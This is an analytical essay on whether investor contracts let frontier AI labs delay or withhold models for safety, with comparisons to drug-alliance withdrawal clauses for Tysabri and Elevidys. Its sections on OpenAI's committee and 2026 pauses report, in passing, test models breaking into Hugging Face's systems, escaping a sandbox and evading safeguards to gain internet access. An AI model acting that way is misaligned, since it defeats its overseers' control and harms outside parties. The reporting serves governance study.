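The safety board also had weaknesses unrelated to investors. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board, and that he was not telling the truth. A lab's own chief executive may be as likely as a partner to bypass a safety review.

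### What Amazon and Google can do with Claude

Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their clouds, but neither has a publicly known licence like Microsoft's. If Anthropic holds back a model, Amazon and Google appear to have no right to launch it themselves. They would lose sales for a while, and their customers might move to another model on the same cloud.

The FTC's staff report found that "multiple partnerships" gave cloud companies access to core technologies such as models, training methods and source code, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise them. Two of the three partnerships the report covered were Anthropic's, so at least one of its investors must have had such access by September 2024. That access may have been only what was needed to sell Claude, since offering a model to cloud customers counts as commercialising it.

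FTC staff describe at least one partnership in which the lab effectively could not release a new model before launching it on the partner's cloud. The lab also could not keep substantially better models for customers who bought directly from it. The staff don't name the companies, but the launch rule resembles Microsoft's right to the first launch on Azure. Elsewhere, they quote a cloud company whose "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers.

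A lab can satisfy such a rule by releasing nothing. The rule constrains the lab more if it wants to start with a small release on its own service, because the cloud partner can insist on being included. The lab might then have to rely on the partner to watch for misuse, or postpone the release until both are ready.

A held-back model's abilities can also spread through shared information, even if the partner has no right to sell the model. The FTC's staff found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on those outputs. One company described employees working inside its partner as "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge about technology. If an investor had this sort of access to an unreleased model, the lab might help a competitor build something similar even while keeping the model off the market.

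An investor that distributes several labs' models also has less reason to complain about a delay at one of them. Microsoft now works with Anthropic too, so it can offer its customers Claude while they wait for a new OpenAI model. But this competition might make OpenAI less willing to delay a release. Foley quotes the analyst David Berry, who observes that Microsoft can choose the best models to offer, while OpenAI has to keep its models good enough to attract cloud companies.

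### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. The partners it named at the start included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which had invested in Anthropic or promised to.

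The presence of these companies is weak evidence that investors get special treatment. They run much of the world's cloud infrastructure and write software that billions of people use, so a programme to protect important software would almost have to include them. Anthropic also included Apple and the Linux Foundation, which aren't known to own any of its shares. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had given access to an investor with little software to defend, or refused it to a company with a lot to defend.

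Early access may still have made the restriction easier for investors to accept. Amazon could not sell the model to everyone, but it could use it to secure its own systems. The arrangement also let several of Anthropic's rivals see what its best model could do.

Anthropic chose who received the model and for what purpose. A partner with a licence like Microsoft's might have had a claim to the model even if Anthropic didn't want to share it.

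### Dividing a drug by country

A drug company may buy the rights to a medicine in some countries but not others. Lerner and Merges counted the right to market a product everywhere as a separate control right, which a funder might not get.

Suppose a research firm keeps the American rights to its drug and sells the European rights to a partner. Several patients in a trial develop liver trouble, and the research firm postpones its American launch. The partner may see the same results and still launch in Europe, if regulators there agree. The research firm's caution then protects only American patients.

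National borders offer much less protection from an AI model. If OpenAI held back a model that was good at hacking and Microsoft released it, criminals could use it to attack hospitals in any country. OpenAI's delay would lose it sales and prevent little of the harm. A lab that expects its partner to release a model anyway therefore has less reason to delay.

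## Safety clauses and the bodies that can order a stop

When two companies divide the rights to a drug by country, they also have to agree on who can withdraw it from sale in each country. They often keep these rules separate from those for commercial decisions such as marketing, because people could die if a dispute delayed a withdrawal.

Two contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission show how such rules work. Biogen and Elan's *Antegren Development and Marketing Collaboration Agreement* (2000) covers a multiple sclerosis treatment that the companies later sold as Tysabri. Sarepta and Roche's *License, Collaboration, and Option Agreement* (2019) covers Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Patients later died after receiving each drug, and the partners had to decide whether to stop.

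### Who has the deciding vote

Both alliances have a joint steering committee, where managers from the two companies approve research plans and budgets. Biogen and Elan each appointed three members, and the committee could decide only by unanimous vote. If the members couldn't agree, the dispute went to a separate procedure that could bring in the two chief executives.

A unanimity rule can be ambiguous in an emergency. If both companies must agree to continue a trial, either can stop it, but if both must agree to stop, either can keep it going. Biogen and Elan's committee had to decide whether to continue developing the drug for each disease, but that requirement doesn't settle what happens while members disagree.

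Sarepta and Roche also require unanimity, with one vote for each company. A dispute goes first to Sarepta's chief executive and Roche's head of partnering. If they can't settle it, Sarepta has the final say on some subjects and Roche on others, though the public copy omits the lists. An outside regulatory consultant decides certain disputes about the development plan, and neither company may nominate a firm it has used before. Neither can use its final say to make the other break the law or ignore a regulator's requirements.

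In each country, the company that deals with the regulator decides whether to withdraw Elevidys from sale and for how long, without needing the committee's approval. That company is Sarepta in the United States and Roche elsewhere. The two companies should discuss the reasons before Roche withdraws the drug outside the United States, but Roche can act first if it thinks it should. Sarepta can propose a withdrawal there but can't insist on one.

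Roche pays for a withdrawal in the countries it covers unless Sarepta's breach of contract caused the problem. The expense might make Roche hesitate, but Sarepta can't block the withdrawal to protect its royalties.

### Who can stop a trial

American rules make one company, called the sponsor, legally responsible for each trial. If the sponsor concludes that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, it must stop the affected trials within five working days. It can therefore suspend a dangerous trial even if its partner objects. Sarepta is responsible for the joint global trials of Elevidys, including those in Roche's markets, and Roche is responsible for the trials it runs only for those markets.

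Large trials often also have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians from outside the companies. Suppose half of 1,000 patients receive a placebo, and ten patients develop liver trouble. The companies don't know who received what, so they see only the total. The committee can see that nine of the ten took the drug, and it can recommend stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it would have to justify ignoring the advice.

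The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can overrule both partners with a clinical hold, an order that prevents a trial from starting or suspends one in progress. No contract can waive a hold, and the sponsor has to resolve the FDA's concerns before the trial can proceed.

All these decisions depend on partners sharing what they know. If a side effect kills one patient in 1,000 and each partner has treated 2,000, each might see two deaths and put them down to chance. If they pool their reports, they would see four deaths with the same unusual cause, which are harder to dismiss. Biogen and Elan agreed that their safety staff would meet within 60 days of the contract taking effect to decide how to exchange such reports. Sarepta and Roche agreed that Sarepta would keep a single worldwide safety database.

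### Delays, promises and departures

Drug alliance contracts often require "commercially reasonable efforts", which roughly means a company must work as hard on the shared drug as it would on a similar drug of its own. Without an exception for safety pauses, a company that paused might face a claim that it had failed to make those efforts.

Under Biogen and Elan's definition, the effort they owed each other depended partly on the drug's safety, and development timetables were "subject to delays caused by issues of safety and efficacy". Either company could therefore have postponed a trial after a patient's death without breaking its promise, even if its partner lost money.

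The explicit exception for delays covered only development, which ended when regulators approved the drug for the disease in question. A company that stopped selling an approved drug would have had to rely on the broader wording about normal effort. Roche has a similar duty to sell Elevidys in countries where it has the necessary approvals. If it decides not to sell the drug in one of them, it must tell Sarepta why.

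Some alliances also let a partner leave immediately on safety grounds, but leaving is a poor way to protect patients. Either Biogen or Elan could end their contract on 60 days' notice for any reason, but the company that left had to give the other an exclusive licence and transfer its regulatory filings. If Biogen had thought the drug too dangerous and Elan had disagreed, Biogen's departure would have put Elan in sole charge.

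### Tysabri in 2005

The FDA approved Tysabri in November 2004. In February 2005, Biogen and Elan suspended sales and trials after learning that two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. They then rechecked earlier patients and found a third case in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. That patient had died in 2003, and doctors had mistaken the PML for a brain tumour.

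The contract probably made it easier to stop. BioWorld reported that each company took a 50% interest in the alliance, so neither could keep most of the profit from continuing while its partner bore the damage. The safety wording would also have given either company a defence if the other objected.

Elan joined in the suspension of Tysabri even though Biogen could afford it more easily. Biogen already sold another multiple sclerosis drug, Avonex, which brought in $364.6 million in the first half of 2000, and patients who gave up Tysabri might go back to it. Elan had no such substitute and had come close to collapse in 2002. On the day of the announcement, Biogen's shares fell by about 43% and Elan's by about 70%.

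The two companies might have behaved differently without a regulator. The FDA put the trials on hold, and it could have acted against sales if the companies had continued them. Further deaths would also have brought lawsuits.

Tysabri returned to the market in 2006 under a programme that restricted who could receive it. Biogen Idec, as Biogen was called after a merger, later warned that the risk of PML rises with longer treatment and with previous use of drugs that suppress the immune system. The alliance also survived, and according to Elan and Biogen Idec's *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2013), the two companies had developed and sold Tysabri together since 2000 under the original contract.

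### Elevidys in 2025

Two teenagers who had received Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy, died of liver failure in the first half of 2025. Both had lost the ability to walk, and in June Sarepta and Roche stopped supplying the drug for such patients. In July the public learned of a third death, in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same kind of virus to carry the gene. The FDA put a clinical hold on trials of Sarepta's related therapies and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys.

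Sarepta refused at first, arguing that it had seen no new danger in patients who could still walk. It complied three days later, citing its need for a good working relationship with the FDA. Roche separately paused shipments in some countries outside the United States. About a week after Sarepta complied, the FDA said shipments could resume for patients who could walk.

A clinical hold could not have stopped the shipments, because it applies to trials and Elevidys was already on sale. The FDA would have had to take a further legal step, such as suspending the drug's licence. The agency first made a request, which Sarepta was free to refuse.

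The contract allowed Roche and Sarepta to reach different decisions. Roche couldn't stop American shipments or force Sarepta to continue them, and Sarepta couldn't overrule a pause by Roche. Each company was free to stop, but neither could restrain the other if it acted recklessly.

The two also had very different amounts at stake. Roche (2019) announced that it would pay $750 million in cash and buy $400 million of shares. Sarepta (2019) expected royalties equal to a mid-teens percentage of Roche's sales and kept all the American rights, so it would bear nearly all the loss from a pause in the United States. Elevidys had provided more than half of Sarepta's product sales in early 2025, and the company had just announced about 500 job cuts. The drug was only a small part of Roche's business.

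Sarepta's finances are a plausible reason for its refusal. Its medical argument was also serious, since the FDA soon accepted the distinction between patients who could walk and those who couldn't. There is no public sign that Roche, its partner and shareholder, pressed Sarepta either way. An AI lab that got half its sales from one model might resist a request to withdraw it for financial reasons, even without strategic investors.

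### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a trial's independent monitors is the Safety and Security Committee of its non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee before they let OpenAI reorganise in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's terms, and the California Attorney General and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's.

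The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed that a contract between the foundation and the commercial company would give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

On safety and security matters, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must disregard stockholders' financial interests. If Amazon complained that a delay would reduce the value of its shares, the directors could not lawfully give the complaint any weight. Anthropic's directors could take Amazon's losses into account, because they have only the ordinary duty to balance stockholders' financial interests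 with other interests.

A director might be able to get around OpenAI's rule by arguing that the company needs Amazon's conditional $35 billion to pursue its mission, and that a delay would harm the mission by putting that money at risk.

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for delays twice, had delayed other models by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose September review came from staff of two advocacy groups, cites this testimony. It is better evidence than an untested written power, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and OpenAI hasn't published when or why the committee asked for the delays.

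The committee is less independent than a trial's monitors. When Not For Private Gain published its review, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who was not on the commercial board, and Paul Christiano's appointment to the foundation's board appears to meet that requirement. The campaign also found no public evidence that the foundation had dedicated staff to oversee the company. The committee's part-time members may therefore have to rely on OpenAI's employees for the evidence they use to assess the company.

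An order to stop a release may also come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm occurred during testing, before any decision about release. The committee's responsibilities include development, but outsiders don't know whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs.

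Amazon and Microsoft are not parties to California's memorandum. If the committee halted a model, OpenAI would still owe its cloud bills, and Amazon could presumably still withhold money tied to a milestone OpenAI had missed.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's rules for dangerous models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote and can change. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could review these decisions but had no vote on them. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

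The policy also committed Anthropic not to train or release models above certain danger thresholds until it had suitable safeguards, a promise that worked somewhat like a clinical hold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Mowshowitz concluded from the October registration statement that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own and wanted the whole industry to slow down. He also noted the company's claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI.

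Anthropic can still delay a model whenever it chooses. But before February it could have told Google that a fixed rule required the delay. Now it would have to defend the delay as its own judgement, which an investor can more easily dispute. Anthropic signed its share agreement with Google in March, though no public evidence connects the agreement to the February change.

### What governments can order

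In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request followed talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

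The FDA also began with a request to Sarepta, but it could have moved to suspend the drug's licence if Sarepta had kept refusing. AI models don't need such a licence.

The difference between a request and an order could also affect a lab's contracts. Companies often agree to excuse delays required by law, but they may not excuse voluntary ones. OpenAI might then be better protected by waiting for an order than by cooperating early.

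California has some power to hold labs to their own rules. Under SB 53, a state law, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI wrote a separate, narrower framework to comply with this law. The narrower framework leaves out the main framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, so California might be unable to penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking that commitment.

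The European Commission has had a stronger power since August 2026. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the European Union, and can fine the company if it doesn't comply.

### Does any investor agreement excuse a safety delay?

No published agreement between a frontier lab and a strategic investor expressly excuses a safety delay. The table shows whether each of the main obligations and conditions described in earlier sections allows for one.

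| Term | Possible effect of a safety delay | Published safety exception |
|---|---|---|
| Google's revenue targets for Anthropic | Google may defer money | None |
| Amazon's capacity milestones for Anthropic | Money may arrive late if Anthropic orders less capacity | None |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud payments | Anthropic still pays | None |
| Amazon's milestones for OpenAI | Up to $35 billion may arrive late | None |
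| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Microsoft may have rights to a model that OpenAI holds back | "Appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI |

The guardrails limit how Microsoft can use a model. They don't give OpenAI more time to meet an obligation.

An unpublished exception for safety delays could exist, perhaps among the undisclosed adjustments to Anthropic's shortfall payments. But Anthropic would probably have had to tell investors about any clause that reduced its largest bills during such a delay.

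General contract terms are unlikely to excuse a lab that delays a model for safety reasons. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting its obligations. The contract between Sarepta and Roche lists embargoes, war, epidemics, fire and natural disasters. A lab's decision to delay a model is within its control, and a lab with enough cash could still make the payments it owes.

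### What a safety clause might say

Labs and investors could borrow much of a safety clause from drug alliances:

1. The lab may invoke the clause if a model fails a safety test that the lab described before training it, if the lab's safety committee orders a delay in writing, or if a government requests or orders one.
2. Revenue targets and technical milestones move back by the length of the delay, up to six months in any two years.
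3. Minimum payments remain due on time, but the lab may use the idle capacity during the following year.
4. During the delay, neither the lab nor the investor may sell the model or use it for anything except safety work.
5. If the investor disputes the delay, an expert who has worked for neither side decides within 30 days whether the clause applies. The expert rules only on the money and cannot order a release.

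The second term would remove the financial penalty in the earlier example, where a three-month delay made Anthropic miss Google's revenue target. Google would check Anthropic's twelve-month revenue three months later, by which time it would have caught up with what it would have been without the delay.

Including government requests in the first term would let a lab cooperate early without losing its protection. The fourth term would stop a partner with a licence from launching the model while the lab was still testing it.

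### Could a lab use the clause to escape a bad bargain?

An investor might worry that a lab with too much computing capacity, or disappointing sales, would claim to have found a danger in order to avoid a payment. The worry is reasonable, because a badly written safety clause would let the lab do this.

Suppose the clause cancelled minimum payments during a delay. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google come to about $1.9 billion over six weeks. In the earlier calculation, Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion of margin by launching a model six weeks late. If it had no use for Google's capacity, it could therefore gain about $600 million by inventing a danger. Under the third term above, it would still pay the $1.9 billion on time and would also lose the margin, so it would have no reason to invent one.

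Revenue targets are harder to protect. A lab gives up few sales by holding back a disappointing new model, so it might falsely claim a safety problem to gain another three months to reach a target. Biogen and Elan excused delays over efficacy as well as safety, but an AI clause should probably not excuse a delay just because a model is worse than the lab had hoped.

The expert would catch some false claims but not all, because frontier models often do something worrying in tests and a lab looking for an excuse could usually find one. But with the limit of six months in two years, the investor would at worst have to apply its target a few months later than planned, and it could keep its money until then.

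An investor would probably still ask for something in return for letting a lab be late, such as a lower share price or a higher charge for computing. The lab might have to accept such terms, much as Repligen accepted a smaller royalty to keep control of manufacturing.

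## What investors did when labs delayed or refused

No published contract lets a strategic investor veto a safety decision, but an investor can still complain, lobby directors or offer jobs to a lab's staff. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that could have cost their investors a lot of money. The relevant facts for each are what the lab decided, what its investors stood to lose, what they are known to have done, and whether the lab reversed the decision.

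### Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and had built its main AI products on the lab's models. But it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if OpenAI collapsed.

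Several investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. When the talks failed, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

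Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave OpenAI much more believable. Without the offer, they would have had to find other employers or raise money for a new company, and they would have lost access to OpenAI's models. At Microsoft, they could have resumed much of their work because the company had computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

The employees might have forced Altman's return without Microsoft. They wanted him back and had a share sale to protect, and even Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, signed their letter. Microsoft clearly helped reverse the decision, but nobody can say whether the board would have held out if Nadella had stayed neutral.

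People also disagree about whether the dismissal was a safety decision. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

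These accounts can all be true. The directors might have lost trust in Altman partly because of what he told them about safety, without wanting to stop any particular model.

The episode is therefore good evidence that an investor without votes can help overturn a board's decision. It is weaker evidence that such an investor could help overturn a safety delay, because the board did not postpone anything. Microsoft's offer worked because nearly the whole staff was ready to leave, and it seems unlikely that 700 people would resign over a six-week delay to a training run.

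### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US military was about how customers may use a model, not when they can have it. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

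Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1% of what the company earned in the first half of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat to its investors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell to the military, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, at first announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the announcement would have made Amazon choose between its military customers and one of its largest cloud customers. Anthropic argued that the law allowed only a ban on using Claude in military contracts.

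Reuters reported in early March that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm the dispute, and that Dario Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it is plausible because these investors had a lot to lose. A settlement could have left both of Anthropic's limits in place, so the report doesn't show that the investors wanted Anthropic to give in. No public evidence shows that Amazon asked the company to drop either one.

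Investors' public actions mostly helped Anthropic. Microsoft filed a brief asking the court to block the designation temporarily. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude to customers outside the military. Google, Amazon and other investors kept buying shares while the dispute was unresolved.

Anthropic did not back down. A federal judge granted it a temporary injunction on 26 March, according to the blog essay *Two Anthropics*. In August a district court largely ruled in its favour, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned prospective shareholders that, whoever won, the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

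In this case, the pressure to give in came mainly from the government. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in March, a presidential order would have been enough to explain the decision, though some people would probably have blamed Amazon.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI delayed its own work three times in two months in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The second came in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Later that month OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model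 over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

| What OpenAI delayed | When | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training | About two weeks from mid-August | A model escaped its sandbox | Training resumed |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model gained internet access | Training resumed without live internet access |
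| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | It fell short in alignment tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The training pauses were short, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models throughout. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost investors more, because OpenAI had already paid to train it. But OpenAI was in a good position to wait, because GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, soon accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company. Anthropic's Claude Fable had about 8%, according to IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

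OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, one of the milestones for Amazon's remaining investment, gave Amazon more at stake in the pauses. But an accident could have hurt the listing more than a pause would, so Amazon may have had as much reason to welcome the pauses as to dislike them.

No investor is publicly known to have objected to any of the three delays. Microsoft seems to have had little reason to object to the August pause. In the quarter ending in September, which included the whole pause, Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI.

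Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that talk of slowing down had worried some startups that rely on the labs' models. Worried customers can quickly affect a lab's investors because they may take their spending to another lab.

OpenAI didn't reverse any of these decisions, though it ended each training pause within about two weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because it had fixed the problem or because a longer pause would have been too expensive. They also can't tell whether OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra because it had corrected what was wrong with GPT-6.1 or because losing a month of sales had made it more willing to accept the remaining problems.

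### A new model before the stock-market listing

Investors' opinions seem to have played a more direct part in a decision Anthropic faced that September. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed people, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its stock-market listing to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra.

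IT之家 reports that some investors told Reuters they were reconsidering whether Anthropic was still the leading supplier of AI to businesses. With interest rates rising, investors also wanted to know how soon AI companies would make money. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic was assessing the new model's safety while discussing whether to release it. Anthropic declined to comment.

Hsiao (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors* that Anthropic had to convince buyers of its shares that Claude could keep up with its rivals while also showing that it was willing to move more slowly than it could.

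Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It isn't publicly known whether this was the model that Reuters' sources had described, or whether the listing affected the date. A release before the listing would have made commercial sense anyway, because Anthropic was losing business to OpenAI.

The investors in the Reuters report were mainly considering buying shares at the listing. They had no contracts with Anthropic. Amazon and Google did, but neither is reported to have asked for a new model. A company about to sell more than $80 billion of shares has to care what buyers think, and this pressure would have existed even if Anthropic had never taken money from a cloud company.

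### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

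Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. The pause had delayed some launches. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling these limits on release and internal use "costly". The six-week delay applies to training, though some news reports confused it with the other decisions. Anthropic has not said how long the pause on releases would last.

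Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing customers kept their access to Claude. Anthropic also began moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. This might matter more to investors than the six-week delay, since Anthropic had earlier moved dozens of other people and said those moves were indefinite.

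The six-week training delay should cost Anthropic a few percent of its cash at most, but the pause on releases could cost more.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are not known to have objected to either decision. But less than a week had passed by 5 December, and no known contract would have given them an immediate reason to act. Even Google's revenue targets cover twelve months, so a delay announced in November was unlikely to affect those targets until well into 2027.

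### A 15.9% rise in one day

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and closed up 15.9% at $106.45 (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). This rise alone doesn't show that investors like safety delays.

The one-day rise of 15.9% looks far too large to be explained by the six-week delay. Google's 13.4% of Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion, so the whole company was worth at least about $750 billion, and the rise would have added more than $100 billion to that. Even if shareholders thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, it is hard to see how six weeks could be worth that much.

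Other news probably explains much of it. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the AI industry that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The rumours alarmed people who worry about internet security, but shareholders could have seen them as a sign that Anthropic's unreleased models were extraordinarily capable. Anthropic had not confirmed them at the time. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

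The market was closed over the weekend, so Monday's opening price reflected both the rumours and Amodei's essay. Nobody can separate their effects using that price alone. More than half of the day's rise came after the opening, when shareholders had already been able to react to the delay.

A more careful study would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on the same day and look at several delays instead of one. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, so it had no earlier delays to compare and little record of how much its share price normally moved.

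We also can't infer from the price what Google and Amazon thought of the delay, because the people trading that Monday were mainly public shareholders. The rise may still have pleased Google, since a $100 billion stake gains about $16 billion from a 15.9% increase.

Anthropic's managers had some reason to fear that a delay so soon after the listing would lower the share price, but it plainly didn't. If that fear had kept them from proposing other delays, they should now find it easier to do so.

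### What Amodei says about commercial pressure

In his September essay on slowing down AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. He writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", but he makes only one promise on its behalf, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He thinks the rest of his plan needs other companies or governments to take part, and argues that if the labs slowed down together, none would have to give up its commercial advantage.

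Anthropic had already started to slow down on its own when Amodei wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) in November. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei gave examples in October, saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away companies controlled from China.

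If Amodei is right about Mythos, its delay was much longer than the six weeks he announced in November, and the model was already finished. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April and still raised $65 billion the next month. Investors may not have minded the restriction because it drew attention to how capable the model was.

In these passages, Amodei blames competition between AI companies for the pressure to move fast and doesn't describe a shareholder asking for anything. That is weak evidence that no shareholder did, since a chief executive would be unwise to criticize Google in public while relying on its chips. *Two Anthropics* reports that he told Fortune that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure, but that pressure could also come from customers and rivals.

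Amodei also thinks that caution can help a lab's business. In what he calls the "race to the top", a lab known for responsible practices attracts better staff and sometimes more customers, so other labs copy it. On this view, a delay is partly an investment in Anthropic's reputation, and a patient shareholder might approve of it. *Two Anthropics* doubts that the theory explains as much as Amodei thinks, because labs that face similar regulators might adopt similar safety policies without copying one another.

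The October registration statement left Mowshowitz with the impression that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also thought the company was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, although Nolan found that about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages were about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Five weeks later Anthropic postponed its next model without waiting for anyone else. The prospectus may have understated what its managers were willing to do, because lawyers usually discourage a company from making promises in a prospectus that it might not keep. The managers might also have changed their minds in November, or preferred to announce the delay after they had collected the money.

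The last of these would be a mild form of investor influence, because the prospect of selling shares would have delayed or muted the announcement but not prevented the decision. Knowing when Anthropic decided to postpone the training run would help settle the question, but outsiders don't have that information.

### Were the delays large enough to test investors?

An investor that says nothing about a trivial delay might still object to a serious one. Critics of Anthropic think its November delay was close to trivial. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that postponing the training run would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

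A six-week delay to a training run can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its research continues in the meantime. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better training methods, so a run that starts in January may produce a better model than one that would have started in November. Anthropic loses only the progress that depends on having the new model early.

Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week wait would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress on those tasks in six weeks as it previously made in twelve.

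But the delay was three days, much shorter than the "extra year or two" for safety research whose benefits Amodei wrote about in September.

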